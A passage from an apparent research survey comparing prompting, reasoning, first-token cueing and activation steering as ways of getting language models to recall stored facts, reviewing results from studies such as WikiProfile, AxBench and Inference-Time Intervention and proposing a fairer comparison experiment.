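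Even this may overstate the effect. Some of the success rates use only ten samples, and random error in the clean rate flattens the line whether or not false facts do harm. The comparison also can't establish causation, since a bad start could lead to both a false fact and a wrong answer. Inserting a false fact into otherwise sound thinking would be a more direct test.

Keeping only samples that stated facts, all of them true, raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Much of that gain came from keeping samples that stated any facts, true or not, which gave 30.2% and 58.4%. Checking the facts requires a web search, and a system that can search could look up the answer instead. Gekhman and colleagues see more promise in using such checks during training, to reward thinking that states only true facts.

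### Asking a model to think harder

Models trained to reason don't seem to reason about facts as well as they can unless prompted to. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested four such models on two general question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised accuracy by 0.8 points on average. On a mathematics benchmark, the same phrase slightly lowered accuracy in three of the four models, perhaps because training had already taught them to reason well about mathematics.

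Having the models think at all was far more important. When the researchers forced the three open models to skip their thinking, accuracy fell by 6.9 points on average. The effect varied widely:

| Model | TriviaQA, thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking on, with "think step-by-step" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4% | 55.1% | 56.1% |
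| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | not tested | 90.8% | 91.5% |

The smallest model gained least, as one would expect if it had stored few of the facts to begin with.

Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA questions, reinforcing the thinking that led to correct answers. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. On SimpleQA, it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, too small a change to rule out chance. This is discouraging for recovering long-tail knowledge, because SimpleQA is the closest of the three to a test of rare facts. A model of this size may not have stored most of the SimpleQA answers.

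It isn't clear what the model learned. Its thinking was only slightly longer after training (an average of 107 tokens, up from 94) and didn't look better to the researchers. The trained model often just gave the right answer sooner. Some of the improvement could therefore be better guessing, which the training also rewards.

Calderon and colleagues found that rewording the question had no significant effect on overall accuracy on WikiProfile. A new wording may still recover a particular fact, as "created by" did for a fact about DirectX.

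### Supplying the first token of the answer

Many wrong answers go wrong at the first token. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found that a model's uncertainty was highest at that token, and that this uncertainty alone predicted whether the answer would be correct almost as well as the average uncertainty over the whole answer. They then asked how many errors would disappear if the model got the first token right.

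In First-Token Cueing, the researchers split the correct answer into tokens, prefill the model's reply with the first one, and let the model continue. They do this for every question, including those the model answers correctly without help, so they can also see whether the cue does harm. For the bassist of Love and Money, the cue might be "Bobby", and the model would have to add "Paterson". A second language model then judges whether the completed answer is right.

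If an answer is only one token long, the cue gives all of it away. The main results therefore cover only answers of two or more tokens, which excludes about a tenth of the English questions. The researchers tested 16 open models, with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters, on three sets of general questions. These are the results for the smallest and largest Gemma, Llama and Qwen models:

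| Model | Wrong without the cue | Errors corrected | Correct answers broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3 270M | 93.8% | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 33.3% | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 66.6% | 44.2% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 25.0% | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 85.0% | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 32.3% | 44.5% | 4.8% |

Across all 16 models, the cue corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of errors, and in all but the three weakest it corrected between 40% and 50%. It also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, which reduced the net gain. For the largest Llama model, the cue corrected about 1,430 answers and made about 390 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 75% to about 84%.

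Whether prefilling a token helps depends on the token. A random token lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by an average of 22.7 points. In two Llama models, the correct first token raised accuracy by 9 to 23 points, while a plausible but wrong one lowered it by 7 to 15 points on the same questions. A general opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", changed accuracy by less than one point either way.

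### How much does the first token give away?

These controls show that the token has to be the right one, but the right token also reveals part of the answer. As Sok and colleagues point out, someone who is told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact. A corrected error therefore does not prove that the model had stored the answer. The effect depends partly on how much the token reveals. It was larger when the first token was longer, and smaller in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter.

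One way to separate what the model knew from what the cue supplied is to check whether the correct start of the answer was already likely. For each question, the researchers collected the most likely first tokens that together held 95% of the probability. In about two-fifths of the errors made by the two largest Llama models, these tokens included the correct start, so the cue only had to select it. In the other errors, the cue supplied a start that the model was unlikely to produce. It still corrected 40% to 45% of those errors, but they are the cases where guessing is the greatest concern.

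The crossed-cue test checks whether a cue does more than narrow the options. The researchers paired questions whose answers were of the same type, such as two cities, and whose correct first tokens were both missing from the model's own list. They then gave the model each question once with its own correct first token and once with its partner's. If the answers were Paris and London, for example, each question might be tried with "P" and with "L". The pairing also made the two tokens about equally likely according to the model. If narrowing the options were the cue's only effect, the model should continue from either token with equal confidence.

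The two cues changed the models' answers about equally often. But the models were more confident after the correct cue in 60% to 67% of questions, depending on the model, compared with 50% expected by chance. So the models seem to recognise some correct starts that they wouldn't have produced.

The size of this preference suggests that models don't recognize many of the facts. If a model always preferred the correct start when it had stored the fact, and otherwise had no preference, a rate of 60% would mean that it had stored 20% of the facts, and a rate of 67% would mean 34%. Real models probably don't fit these assumptions exactly, since a model might store a fact without preferring the correct start, or prefer the correct start because of loosely related knowledge. Still, the result doesn't show that most of the errors corrected by a cue were recall failures.

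As a second piece of evidence, Sok and colleagues had the models answer each question 16 times with step-by-step reasoning, and counted an error as recoverable if any of the 16 answers was right. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this recovered 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. They take such a recovery as a sign that the model has stored the fact, a criterion they attribute to Calderon and colleagues. But WikiProfile's storage test turns thinking off to limit guessing, and allowing 16 attempts makes a correct guess even more likely. The overlap between the two methods might only mean that both work best on answers that are easy to guess.

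As with WikiProfile's passages, questions about events after the training data ends would be a more direct check.

First-Token Cueing can't be used in practice because the cue comes from the correct answer. Sok and colleagues tried a version without using the correct answer, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model starting its answer with each of 36 characters and then selecting the answer it scored highest. For two-thirds of the questions, at least one of the candidates was correct. But the model usually scored its original wrong answer higher, and the search gained about as much as beam search, a standard way of comparing several likely continuations.

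### What stays unrecalled, and what recovery costs

Even with thinking, the strongest models on WikiProfile fail to recall 11% to 12% of all facts despite having stored them. The share is higher for rare facts. Out of every 1,000 rare facts, Gemini-3-Pro has stored but fails to recall about 347 without thinking. Thinking recovers about 190 of these and leaves about 157. The same calculation for 1,000 popular facts leaves about 41. The model would still recall some of these remaining facts in reply to one of the four recall questions.

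Thinking uses few tokens per question, but many more than the answer itself. GPT-OSS-20B used an average of 94 tokens for thinking, while answers to questions like these are usually three or four tokens long. Most of this thinking is unnecessary, since the strongest models need it for only 10% to 20% of the WikiProfile facts. Calderon and colleagues note that to avoid it, a model would have to recognise when its first answer is likely to be wrong. Methods that sample and compare many answers multiply the token count again.

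The effect of thinking on false answers is harder to measure. Calderon and colleagues cite earlier studies with conflicting results on whether thinking makes models hallucinate more. They also found that thinking sometimes produces correct answers about facts the model hasn't stored. They consider such answers less reliable and warn that depending on them may encourage hallucination. Users can't tell from the reply whether the model recalled the answer or worked it out from other facts.

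This matters more for facts rarer than those on Wikipedia. Suppose that thinking recovers 55% of the stored facts a model misses and 10% of the unstored ones. On WikiProfile's rare facts, Gemini-3-Pro would then recover about 49% of everything it misses, and nearly all the recovered answers would come from facts it had stored. In the earlier example of a more obscure collection, where the model missed 18 stored and 50 unstored facts out of every 100, thinking would recover about 15 of those 68, or 22%. A third of the recovered answers would be inferences or guesses.

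## Can steering make a model state a fact it failed to recall?

Steering can correct some factual errors, but in the main experiments so far, a suitable prompt either did better or, in the researchers' view, probably would have. None of these experiments sorts its facts by rarity, so they provide little evidence about long-tail knowledge in particular. The results are modest partly because a steering vector can carry little information.

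### What a fixed vector can carry

Most steering methods add the same vector for every question. One vector can't store thousands of different answers, such as the bassist of Love and Money or the maker of the Volvo B58, so it can only change how the model processes each question.

The effect also depends on the layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation h by a fixed matrix U to get a score for each token (ignoring a rescaling step). Adding a vector there gives

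U(h + αw) = Uh + αUw

The extra term, αUw, is the same for every question, so the vector always favours the same words. If the researcher adds the vector at an earlier layer, later layers combine it with the question, so it can favour different answers to different questions.

Suppose that a toy model scores each possible answer like this:

score = link + f × familiarity

The link is how strongly the model associates the answer with the name in the question, and familiarity is how common the answer is in text generally. The number f is part of the activations at an early layer. It is normally 1, and a steering vector lowers it to 0.2. All the numbers are invented.

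| Question | Answer | Link | Familiarity | Score, f = 1 | Score, f = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who wrote *Choke* (1996)? | Stuart Woods (right) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.2 |
| | Chuck Palahniuk | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Who makes the Volvo B58? | Volvo (right) | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4.4 |
| | BMW | 3 | 5 | 8 | 4.0 |
| Who was Love and Money's bassist? | Bobby Paterson (right) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| | A more famous bassist | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |

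The vector corrects the answers about *Choke* and the Volvo B58 without containing either answer. It makes familiar answers less likely, so the output depends more on the links stored in the model's weights. It doesn't help with Love and Money, because this model has stored no link to Paterson. It can also make a correct answer wrong. If the right answer had a link of 2 and a familiarity of 5, and its rival had 3 and 1, the right answer would win by 7 to 4 without the vector but lose by 3 to 3.2 with it.

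Suppose a vector made from the answer adds 8 to the score of "Stuart Woods". The model then gets *Choke* right by 12 to 6, but it would also get it right, by 9 to 6, if it had stored no link between the book and Woods. If the vector stays on for the Volvo question, "Stuart Woods" scores 9 there too, and the model wrongly names him, a novelist, as the maker of the bus. Testing a vector like this therefore requires the controls described earlier for teaching the model the answer.

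A general vector is probably most useful when the model already ranks the right answer just below the wrong one. When Sok and colleagues supplied the first token of the right answer, they corrected about two-thirds of the errors where the model had ranked that token second to fifth, but less than a third of those where it had ranked below the top thousand.

### Putting a new fact into a vector

*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) tested whether a vector can carry a fact the model has no other way of knowing. Jumle ran the model on an ordinary message with and without a statement such as "My dog's name is Pepper" before it. The vector was the activations with the statement minus those without it, averaged over the message's tokens. In a later conversation that didn't include the statement, Jumle added this vector at three late layers whenever the topic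 was similar.

The vectors worked poorly as a memory for facts. With the statement in the prompt, the two Qwen3.5 models used the fact correctly and coherently in 96% and 98% of replies, compared with at most 15% and 12% with the vector. At a low strength, they usually said they didn't know. At twice the best strength, more than 85% of replies mentioned the fact without using it properly, and most of them got stuck in a loop. Asked for the dog's name, one model wrote "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". The vectors also never raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the dog was called Pepper.

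Jumle argues that a model with the statement in its prompt can use attention to retrieve whatever the current question requires, while a vector is a fixed average of the statement's effect and keeps only what is the same for every question. For a fact, that is little more than the word the model should output. A vector preserves a broad preference better, because being vegetarian, for example, affects every question about food in much the same way. On a scale from −1 to 1, vectors for such preferences moved the models' recommendations by 0.20 and 0.11 in the right direction, compared with 0.72 and 0.81 for a statement in the prompt.

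The study covered only 12 facts, two fairly small models and one way of making vectors. Trained vectors can carry more information, since earlier researchers used them to make a model reproduce whole sentences. Because the facts were new to the models, the experiment tested whether steering could teach facts rather than elicit them. The results still suggest that when a general vector improves factual answers, the facts come from the model's weights.

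One way around the problem is to adjust the steering vector to each question. *Fusion Steering* (2025) tailors the steering strength at different layers to each prompt, to bring the reply closer to a factual target. Some of its example replies improve, but one still names the wrong institution, and another gets closer to the right answer, 7, while losing coherence. Because the method steers toward a known answer, its evaluation has to rule out the possibility that the steering itself supplies that answer.

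### Inference-time intervention

Attention in each layer is the work of many separate parts called heads. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for heads in LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, whose output differed between true and false answers. They trained a probe on each head, using questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark paired with true and false answers. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time, while many others were no better than chance. They picked the 48 best heads and changed the output x of each one for every token the model generated:

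x' = x + ασθ

Here θ is the direction from the average output for false answers to the average for true ones, σ is how much the output normally varies along that direction, and α is the strength, which Li and colleagues set to 15. Together, these changes add one constant vector to each layer, and they point out that a developer could write it into the model permanently. Because the vector is the same for every question, the method cannot supply a different answer to each one.

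TruthfulQA has 817 questions on subjects that people often get wrong, such as whether scholars once thought the Earth was flat. This makes it a test of resisting common falsehoods, which is a different problem from recalling rare facts. In the main comparison, each method could use only 5% of the questions:

| Method | Truthful | Truthful × informative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 31.6% | 30.5% |
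| Fine-tuning | 47.1% | 36.1% |
| Steering | 49.1% | 43.5% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Worked examples and steering | 53.5% | 51.4% |

Steering made the model much more truthful, but it also produced more replies such as "I have no comment", which the benchmark counts as truthful. The informative score, found by dividing the last column by the one before it, fell from about 97% to 89%. Worked examples raised truthfulness just as much without this drop. Adding steering to the examples raised the combined measure by another 1.9 points, which weakly suggests that steering does something the examples don't.

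In a separate test, the model scored 30.5% on the combined measure without steering, 31.2% when steered along a random direction, 34.8% along the probe's own direction, and 42.3% along the direction between the two averages. This is another case in which the best direction for reading a property isn't the best for changing it.

Li and colleagues then tried the same vector, without further tuning, on ordinary factual questions. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, so the number of errors fell by about 9% and 14%, respectively. These results are encouraging because the vector came from different questions.

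On these questions, the researchers checked only whether the model gave the right answer a higher probability than a plausible wrong one written by GPT-4. A model can pass this test and still write a third answer when asked. They didn't test prompting with worked examples on these questions, so the comparison with prompting covers only TruthfulQA.

### Errors on facts the model knows

If a steering vector helps a model use what it has stored, it should correct errors on stored facts and have little effect on other errors. Testing this requires one set of facts the model has stored and another it hasn't. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, had three open models answer questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions six times each, using a neutral prompt with three worked examples. They treated a fact as known if all six replies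 contained the right answer and as unknown if none did, and excluded facts in between.

They then changed the prompt to produce errors on known facts. One version contained three false answers to other questions, and another told a story about a weak student who only needed a passing mark. The models got between 4% and 24% of the known facts wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. Even an instruction to be entirely factual could cause an error. Llama-3.1-8B responded to it by giving Greenland's national animal as the Arctic fox, although it had answered "polar bear" with the neutral prompt.

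The researchers first tried to correct the errors by adding an instruction to the prompt to be "entirely factual and precise" despite any problems in the text. This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of those on unknown facts.

Some of that success may have little to do with the instruction's meaning. In one of the four versions, the prompt that caused the errors already asked for factual and precise answers, yet adding a second, very similar request corrected 17% to 34% of them. The model may have been so close to answering many of these questions correctly that almost any change to the prompt would fix some of the errors. To check this, the researchers would need to know how many right answers the same change makes wrong.

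Steering for this kind of error goes back to *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024). Earlier methods made steering vectors from activations recorded after a model hallucinated, whereas this paper's method aimed to intervene beforehand. The follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used steering to check the division of facts into known and unknown. Steering reduced errors by up to 22% on known facts and by less than 8% on unknown facts.

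They argue that steering can succeed only when the model has the relevant knowledge, so the difference supports their classification. The difference is good evidence, but the premise is too strong, because a vector can also improve a model's guesses, for instance by making the most familiar name less likely. The small gains on unknown facts could come from guessing or from stored facts that the neutral prompt failed to elicit.

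Steering restored some of the right answers that the models had given to a neutral prompt but lost under a worse one, so the 22% doesn't show that steering elicits facts that prompts don't. It also can't be compared directly with the 9% to 51% for the added instruction, which comes from a separate study.

Simhi and colleagues also found that models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even though they know the right one. Some methods that reduced errors well on average did disproportionately badly on these cases.

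### Moving activations to earlier layers

Back-patching takes its vector from the question itself, which avoids the limits of a fixed vector. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used it in *Hopping Too Late* on questions that combine two facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono.

The researchers found that models usually identify Lennon in the early layers and Ono in later ones. If the model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife. To test this, they ran the question once and recorded the activation for one token at a later layer. They then ran the question again, replacing the activation at an earlier layer with the recorded one, so that the model could process the name "Lennon" with layers it had already passed.

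In tests on six models, back-patching produced the right answer to between 32% and 66% of the two-step questions that a model had got wrong despite being able to answer both steps separately. The percentage varied with the model and the token. The activation came from the model's own processing of the same question, so the answer was not supplied from outside.

However, this was an oracle test, because the researchers counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers led to the right answer, and they needed the right answer to know which pair had worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, about 39% of the questions would appear to be corrected. This overstates the risk because neighbouring pairs give similar results, but the study would have been stronger if the researchers had given the unsteered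 model as many attempts. Counting any successful pair also explains why back-patching kept every previously correct answer correct.

Biran and colleagues don't present back-patching as a practical method. They expect chain-of-thought prompting, which lets the model write "John Lennon" before continuing, to be far more effective, though it would be harder to interpret. *From Storage to Access* (2026) argues that when a method has the model write intermediate text, researchers can't cleanly separate the effect of better access to stored facts from the effect of reasoning. Back-patching produces no such text, so it is more useful for finding out why a model failed than for getting the answer.

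### Recalling a fact in another language

A model that answers a question in English but not in Japanese has stored at least some of the knowledge it needs. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Paths Not Taken*, testing Llama-3.2-3B on ten kinds of fact in six languages. They converted each layer's activations into words as if that layer were the last. When the model answered correctly in a language other than English, the English answer usually appeared in the middle layers before the model translated it.

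In about 22% of the errors, the English answer was right at layer 21 but the final answer was wrong. In the other 78%, the right English answer wasn't the model's top choice at that layer. Lu and colleagues made a separate vector for each problem:

- The translation vector is the average activation for prompts that ask for a translation minus the average for prompts that ask for a fact. They added it in the late layers.
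- The recall vector is the average activation at the last token of prompts that begin with five worked examples. They added it at layer 3, at twice its original size.

Neither vector depended on the language or the kind of fact. These are the shares of test questions that the model answered correctly:

| Language | No steering | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
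| Chinese | 2.4% | 24.7% | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| Japanese | 6.5% | 19.5% | 31.5% | 33.9% |
| Korean | 10.5% | 24.2% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| Spanish | 36.2% | 41.2% | 54.0% | 52.8% |
| French | 46.4% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| All five | 20.1% | 31.5% | 39.4% | 41.2% |
| English | 61.3% | 58.9% | 72.2% | 63.7% |

Together, the vectors narrowed the gap between English and the other languages from about 41 points to 22.5. They also worked on kinds of fact left out of their training questions, so they can't simply have been supplying answers from those questions. This is probably the best evidence so far that a fixed vector can help a model state facts it has stored.

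Some of the gain may come from getting the model to answer in the expected form. The recall vector also raised accuracy by 11 points in English, where there was no language barrier. Before steering, the model's leading word in the late layers was often nonsensical, such as "WHAT". With the translation vector, it was more often a meaningful answer. A model that doesn't try to complete the sentence with a fact will fail even if it has stored the right one.

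Whether steering beats prompting depends on the prompt. Steering did better than a three-step procedure in which the model translated the question into English, answered it and translated the answer back. Translation errors accumulated in that procedure. In one case, the model turned a question about the novel *Notre-Dame de Paris* into one about the cathedral. But putting five worked examples in the prompt did better than steering. This isn't surprising, since the recall vector is an average of the activations that such examples produce.

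Lu and colleagues reply that users can't be expected to write several examples just to look up one fact. That is true, but a developer could write them once and add them to every question. Steering would still avoid processing the examples each time. The study used one small model, and most of the facts it tested are well known, such as the colour of a banana and Thailand's main religion. It is still unclear whether the vectors would help as much with rare facts.

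### Why more answers don't mean more knowledge

Many models decline to answer when they don't recognise a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found SAE features linked to this behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two details right and unknown if it got them all wrong.

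One feature was active mostly on known names and another mostly on unknown ones, across all four categories. The first responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the second to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

Steering with these features changed whether the model answered. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma 2 model decline almost every time. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals. Without steering, the model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when this feature was strengthened.

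Attention heads help explain why the model invented details. Some heads in the later layers attend to a name and collect details about it, and they attend more to known names. Strengthening the known-name feature increased this attention. The model then behaved as if it had details to retrieve, although steering hadn't added any.

As with any method that reduces refusals, the extra guesses can look like recall. Suppose that a model answers 40 out of 100 rare questions, gets 20 right and declines the other 60. It has stored the answers to six of those 60. A vector then makes it answer everything, and it recalls all six and guesses five more:

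| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of its answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without steering | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50% |
| With steering | 31 | 69 | 0 | 31% |

Accuracy has risen by 11 points, but only six of those points come from stored facts. The user also gets 49 more false answers and has less reason to trust any given answer. Inference-time intervention had the opposite side effect, making LLaMA-7B more likely to reply that it had no comment.

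### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No published study seems to compare prompting and steering on the same facts, sorted by frequency. The closest is probably *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge* (2024), which divides the subjects of factual questions into five popularity bands. But it compares further training with supplying documents, and doesn't test steering.

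A similar experiment could fill the gap. Researchers would need an open model, so that they can change its activations, and preferably one with public training text, so that they can sort the facts by how many documents mention both the subject and the answer. They would also test whether the model stores each fact, using a test like the one in WikiProfile.

Of the existing question sets, *When Not to Trust Language Models* has about 14,000 questions, or 2,800 for each of five bands, but no test of whether a model has stored the answer. WikiProfile has such a test, but only 430 facts in its rarest fifth. If a model had stored but failed to recall 40% of those, as Gemma3-27B did over the whole benchmark, there would be about 170 to test steering on.

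That is probably too few. Suppose only steering recovers 8% of the missed facts, and only prompting recovers another 4%. The experiment would need about 590 missed facts in each band to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. At the same 40% rate, that would require nearly 1,500 facts per band to start with.

The researchers would divide the facts into three groups, one for making the vectors and prompts, one for choosing among them, and one for the final test. The groups should share as few answers as possible. Prompting and steering should get the same number of example questions and tuning attempts. Li and colleagues set a good example by giving every method the same 5% of TruthfulQA. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, tried at least 96 combinations of layer and strength for their two vectors. A fair prompting baseline would also get 96 attempts, with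 varied instructions and worked examples.

The final test would then compare six conditions on exactly the same questions:

- the plain question
- the best prompt without thinking
- the best prompt with thinking
- the best general vector
- the best prompt and vector together
- an unrelated vector of the same length

The unrelated vector controls for accidental changes, which may be few. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) found that a vector for weddings had a negligible effect on the probabilities of answers to general-knowledge questions. Thinking is a separate condition because it uses many more tokens than steering, and a developer might accept a slightly smaller gain from steering in order to use far fewer tokens.

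Each model would generate only one reply per question. For each frequency band, the researchers would count right answers, false answers and refusals, along with how many right answers each method turned into wrong ones. They would report the same counts for invented names, where any gain must come from guessing. The most informative number would be how many stored facts the model recalls with the prompt and vector together but misses with the best prompt alone. If that number is close to zero, the vector is only a substitute for the prompt that uses less compute. If it is well above zero for the rarest facts, and adding the vector produces few new false answers, steering has recovered facts that prompting missed.

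## Does prompting or steering bring a named concept into the text more reliably?

Prompting brings a named concept into a text more reliably than a simple steering vector does. Steering methods that learn from prompted replies have since matched prompting on AxBench, the main benchmark. But none of the tests below used concepts chosen for their rarity, and all of them measure whether a concept appears in a reply, not whether the claims about it are true.

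### How AxBench scores a reply

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took the concepts in *AXBENCH* from Neuronpedia, a public website with labels for SAE features. Language models wrote most of the labels, which include "biographical information about a person" and "references to rental services and associated equipment". The researchers sampled 500 labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, both small open models from Google.

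The researchers built the steering vectors by contrasting 72 replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept with 72 ordinary replies from the Gemma model. They then tested whether each method could bring the concept into replies to unrelated everyday instructions. For steering, they tried 14 strengths on five instructions and scored the best one on another five. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote a passage telling Gemma to mention the concept even where it seemed out of place, and the researchers put this passage before the instruction.

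GPT-4o-mini also judged the replies. It rated each one 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for staying relevant to the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. In one example, the instruction was to explain natural selection and the concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". With prompting, Gemma's output compared natural selection to an artist chiselling a sculpture. The judge rated it 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the others, so it scored 3 / (1 + ½ + ½), or 1.5. With the SAE vector, Gemma's output included "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and thanks to the attendees for their energy. It was rated 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2.

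The table shows averages over all four layers. ReFT-r1, a method the researchers introduced, trains one vector both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it. The detection column gives the chance that a method rates a text with the concept above one without it. The last column gives the range for the share of replies that scored above zero, based on the scoring rule. Nonzero scores are between 1 and 2, so an average of 0.165 means that between 8% and 17% of replies scored above zero.

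| Method | Detection | Steering score | Replies scoring above 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 45–89% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 27–54% |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 12–24% |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 | 8–17% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 5–10% |

At least five in six replies with an SAE vector failed completely on at least one of the concept, the instruction and fluency. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on the larger Gemma-2-9B, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Both models are small by 2026 standards, so the gap could be wider in the models most people use.

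### Why good detectors steered badly

The linear probe was one of the best methods for detecting a concept but one of the worst for steering towards it. As the toy model with the legal-document number showed, a direction can reveal a property without affecting the output. In AxBench, when Wu and colleagues used their labelled texts to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept, average detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

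The detection test was also fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words, without using Gemma's activations, scored 0.914. A method can therefore do well by detecting typical vocabulary, without finding what makes Gemma write about a subject.

The training examples may have made this worse. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote the texts without it, so a direction that separates the two sets may partly reflect differences in how the two models write. Adding that part of the vector would make Gemma sound more like GPT-4o-mini without making the concept more likely to appear.

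To save computation, the researchers also chose the training settings for most of the vectors by how well they detected concepts rather than how well they steered. This may have hurt methods that could have steered well with other settings, such as one that trained a vector only to make the example replies more likely. That method averaged 0.026, and its sample reply in the paper is gibberish.

Finding a usable steering strength was also difficult. With every method, stronger steering made the replies less relevant to the instruction. In the natural selection example, ReFT-r1 at strength 0.2 gave an ordinary explanation without the concept. At 1.0 it set the explanation in a colourful meadow, and at 1.2 it wrote a fluent passage about sunshine and picnics that never mentioned evolution.

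### Does AxBench test rare concepts?

Wu and colleagues do not describe sampling concepts by frequency or sorting the results by it. Their source, Neuronpedia's list, probably also leaves out much of the tail, because it includes a concept only if an SAE has a feature for it, and SAEs tend to miss rare concepts. The researchers add that the labels tend to describe individual words and often miss broader ideas.

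Rarity could change the comparison in either direction. A prompt that names an obscure concept helps little if the model has barely learned the name. A vector built from 72 example replies might do better, but only because GPT-4o-mini's examples contain the right vocabulary. The vector would then be teaching the model the vocabulary rather than eliciting it, as with the optimised prompts for BERT, and a study would need similar controls to rule this out.

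Rare concepts also have fewer natural examples. AxBench gets around this by having GPT-4o-mini write them, at a cost of less than one US cent per concept. The researchers also trained a language model to turn a written description directly into a ReFT-r1 vector, so that a new concept would need no examples. On concepts the model hadn't seen, these vectors scored 0.415 on one layer of the smaller model and 0.466 on one layer of the larger one, about four-fifths and three-quarters of the scores of ordinary ReFT-r1 vectors on those layers. The language model was trained on thousands of other Neuronpedia labels, so it might do worse on a concept unlike any of them.

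A test on rare concepts wouldn't need much new material, because Wu and colleagues released training examples for about 16,000 concepts per model. Researchers could estimate how often each concept appears in ordinary text, group the concepts by frequency, and compare prompting and steering in each group.

Even that would not test rare facts. The judge is instructed to score the concept only on whether it is clearly present, regardless of logic or grammar, and to score relevance without considering how informative the reply is. A reply that gave a tenant the wrong notice period could still score 2 on everything.

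### Personality traits and public figures

AxBench averages over very different concepts. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, looked at which kinds of behaviour steering handles well. They tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, using a difference in means at layer 15. For prompting, they told the same model who or what it was before asking each question. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100:

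| Behaviours | Example | Steering | Prompting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personality traits | Neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment | Sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering roughly matched prompting on personality traits and misalignment, but fell 22 points behind on character types and 38 on public figures.

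Even where the scores match, the replies were not equally good. Across all the trials, steered replies averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted replies. A neurotic reply scores well in the table even if it ignores the question, but it would score zero on AxBench.

Bas and Novak argue that the difference arises because a trait such as neuroticism is a general tendency, which a single steering vector can strengthen, whereas imitating Marie Curie requires particular facts about her life. They argue that a steering vector can change the style of a reply but can't activate the biographical knowledge behind an identity.

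The same model scored 89.1 on public figures when a prompt told it whom to imitate, so it had stored enough about them to satisfy the judge. If the explanation is right, steering failed to elicit knowledge that a short prompt elicited. This would fit with the limits on what a fixed vector can carry, since different questions to Marie Curie call for different facts.

Steering did much worse than prompting on character types, and often worse on capital letters, although it handled double spacing well. A lack of specific knowledge doesn't explain the poor results very well, since talking like a pirate takes a few stock words and writing in capitals takes no knowledge of the world. These behaviours may instead be hard because the model has to keep up a consistent pattern throughout the reply.

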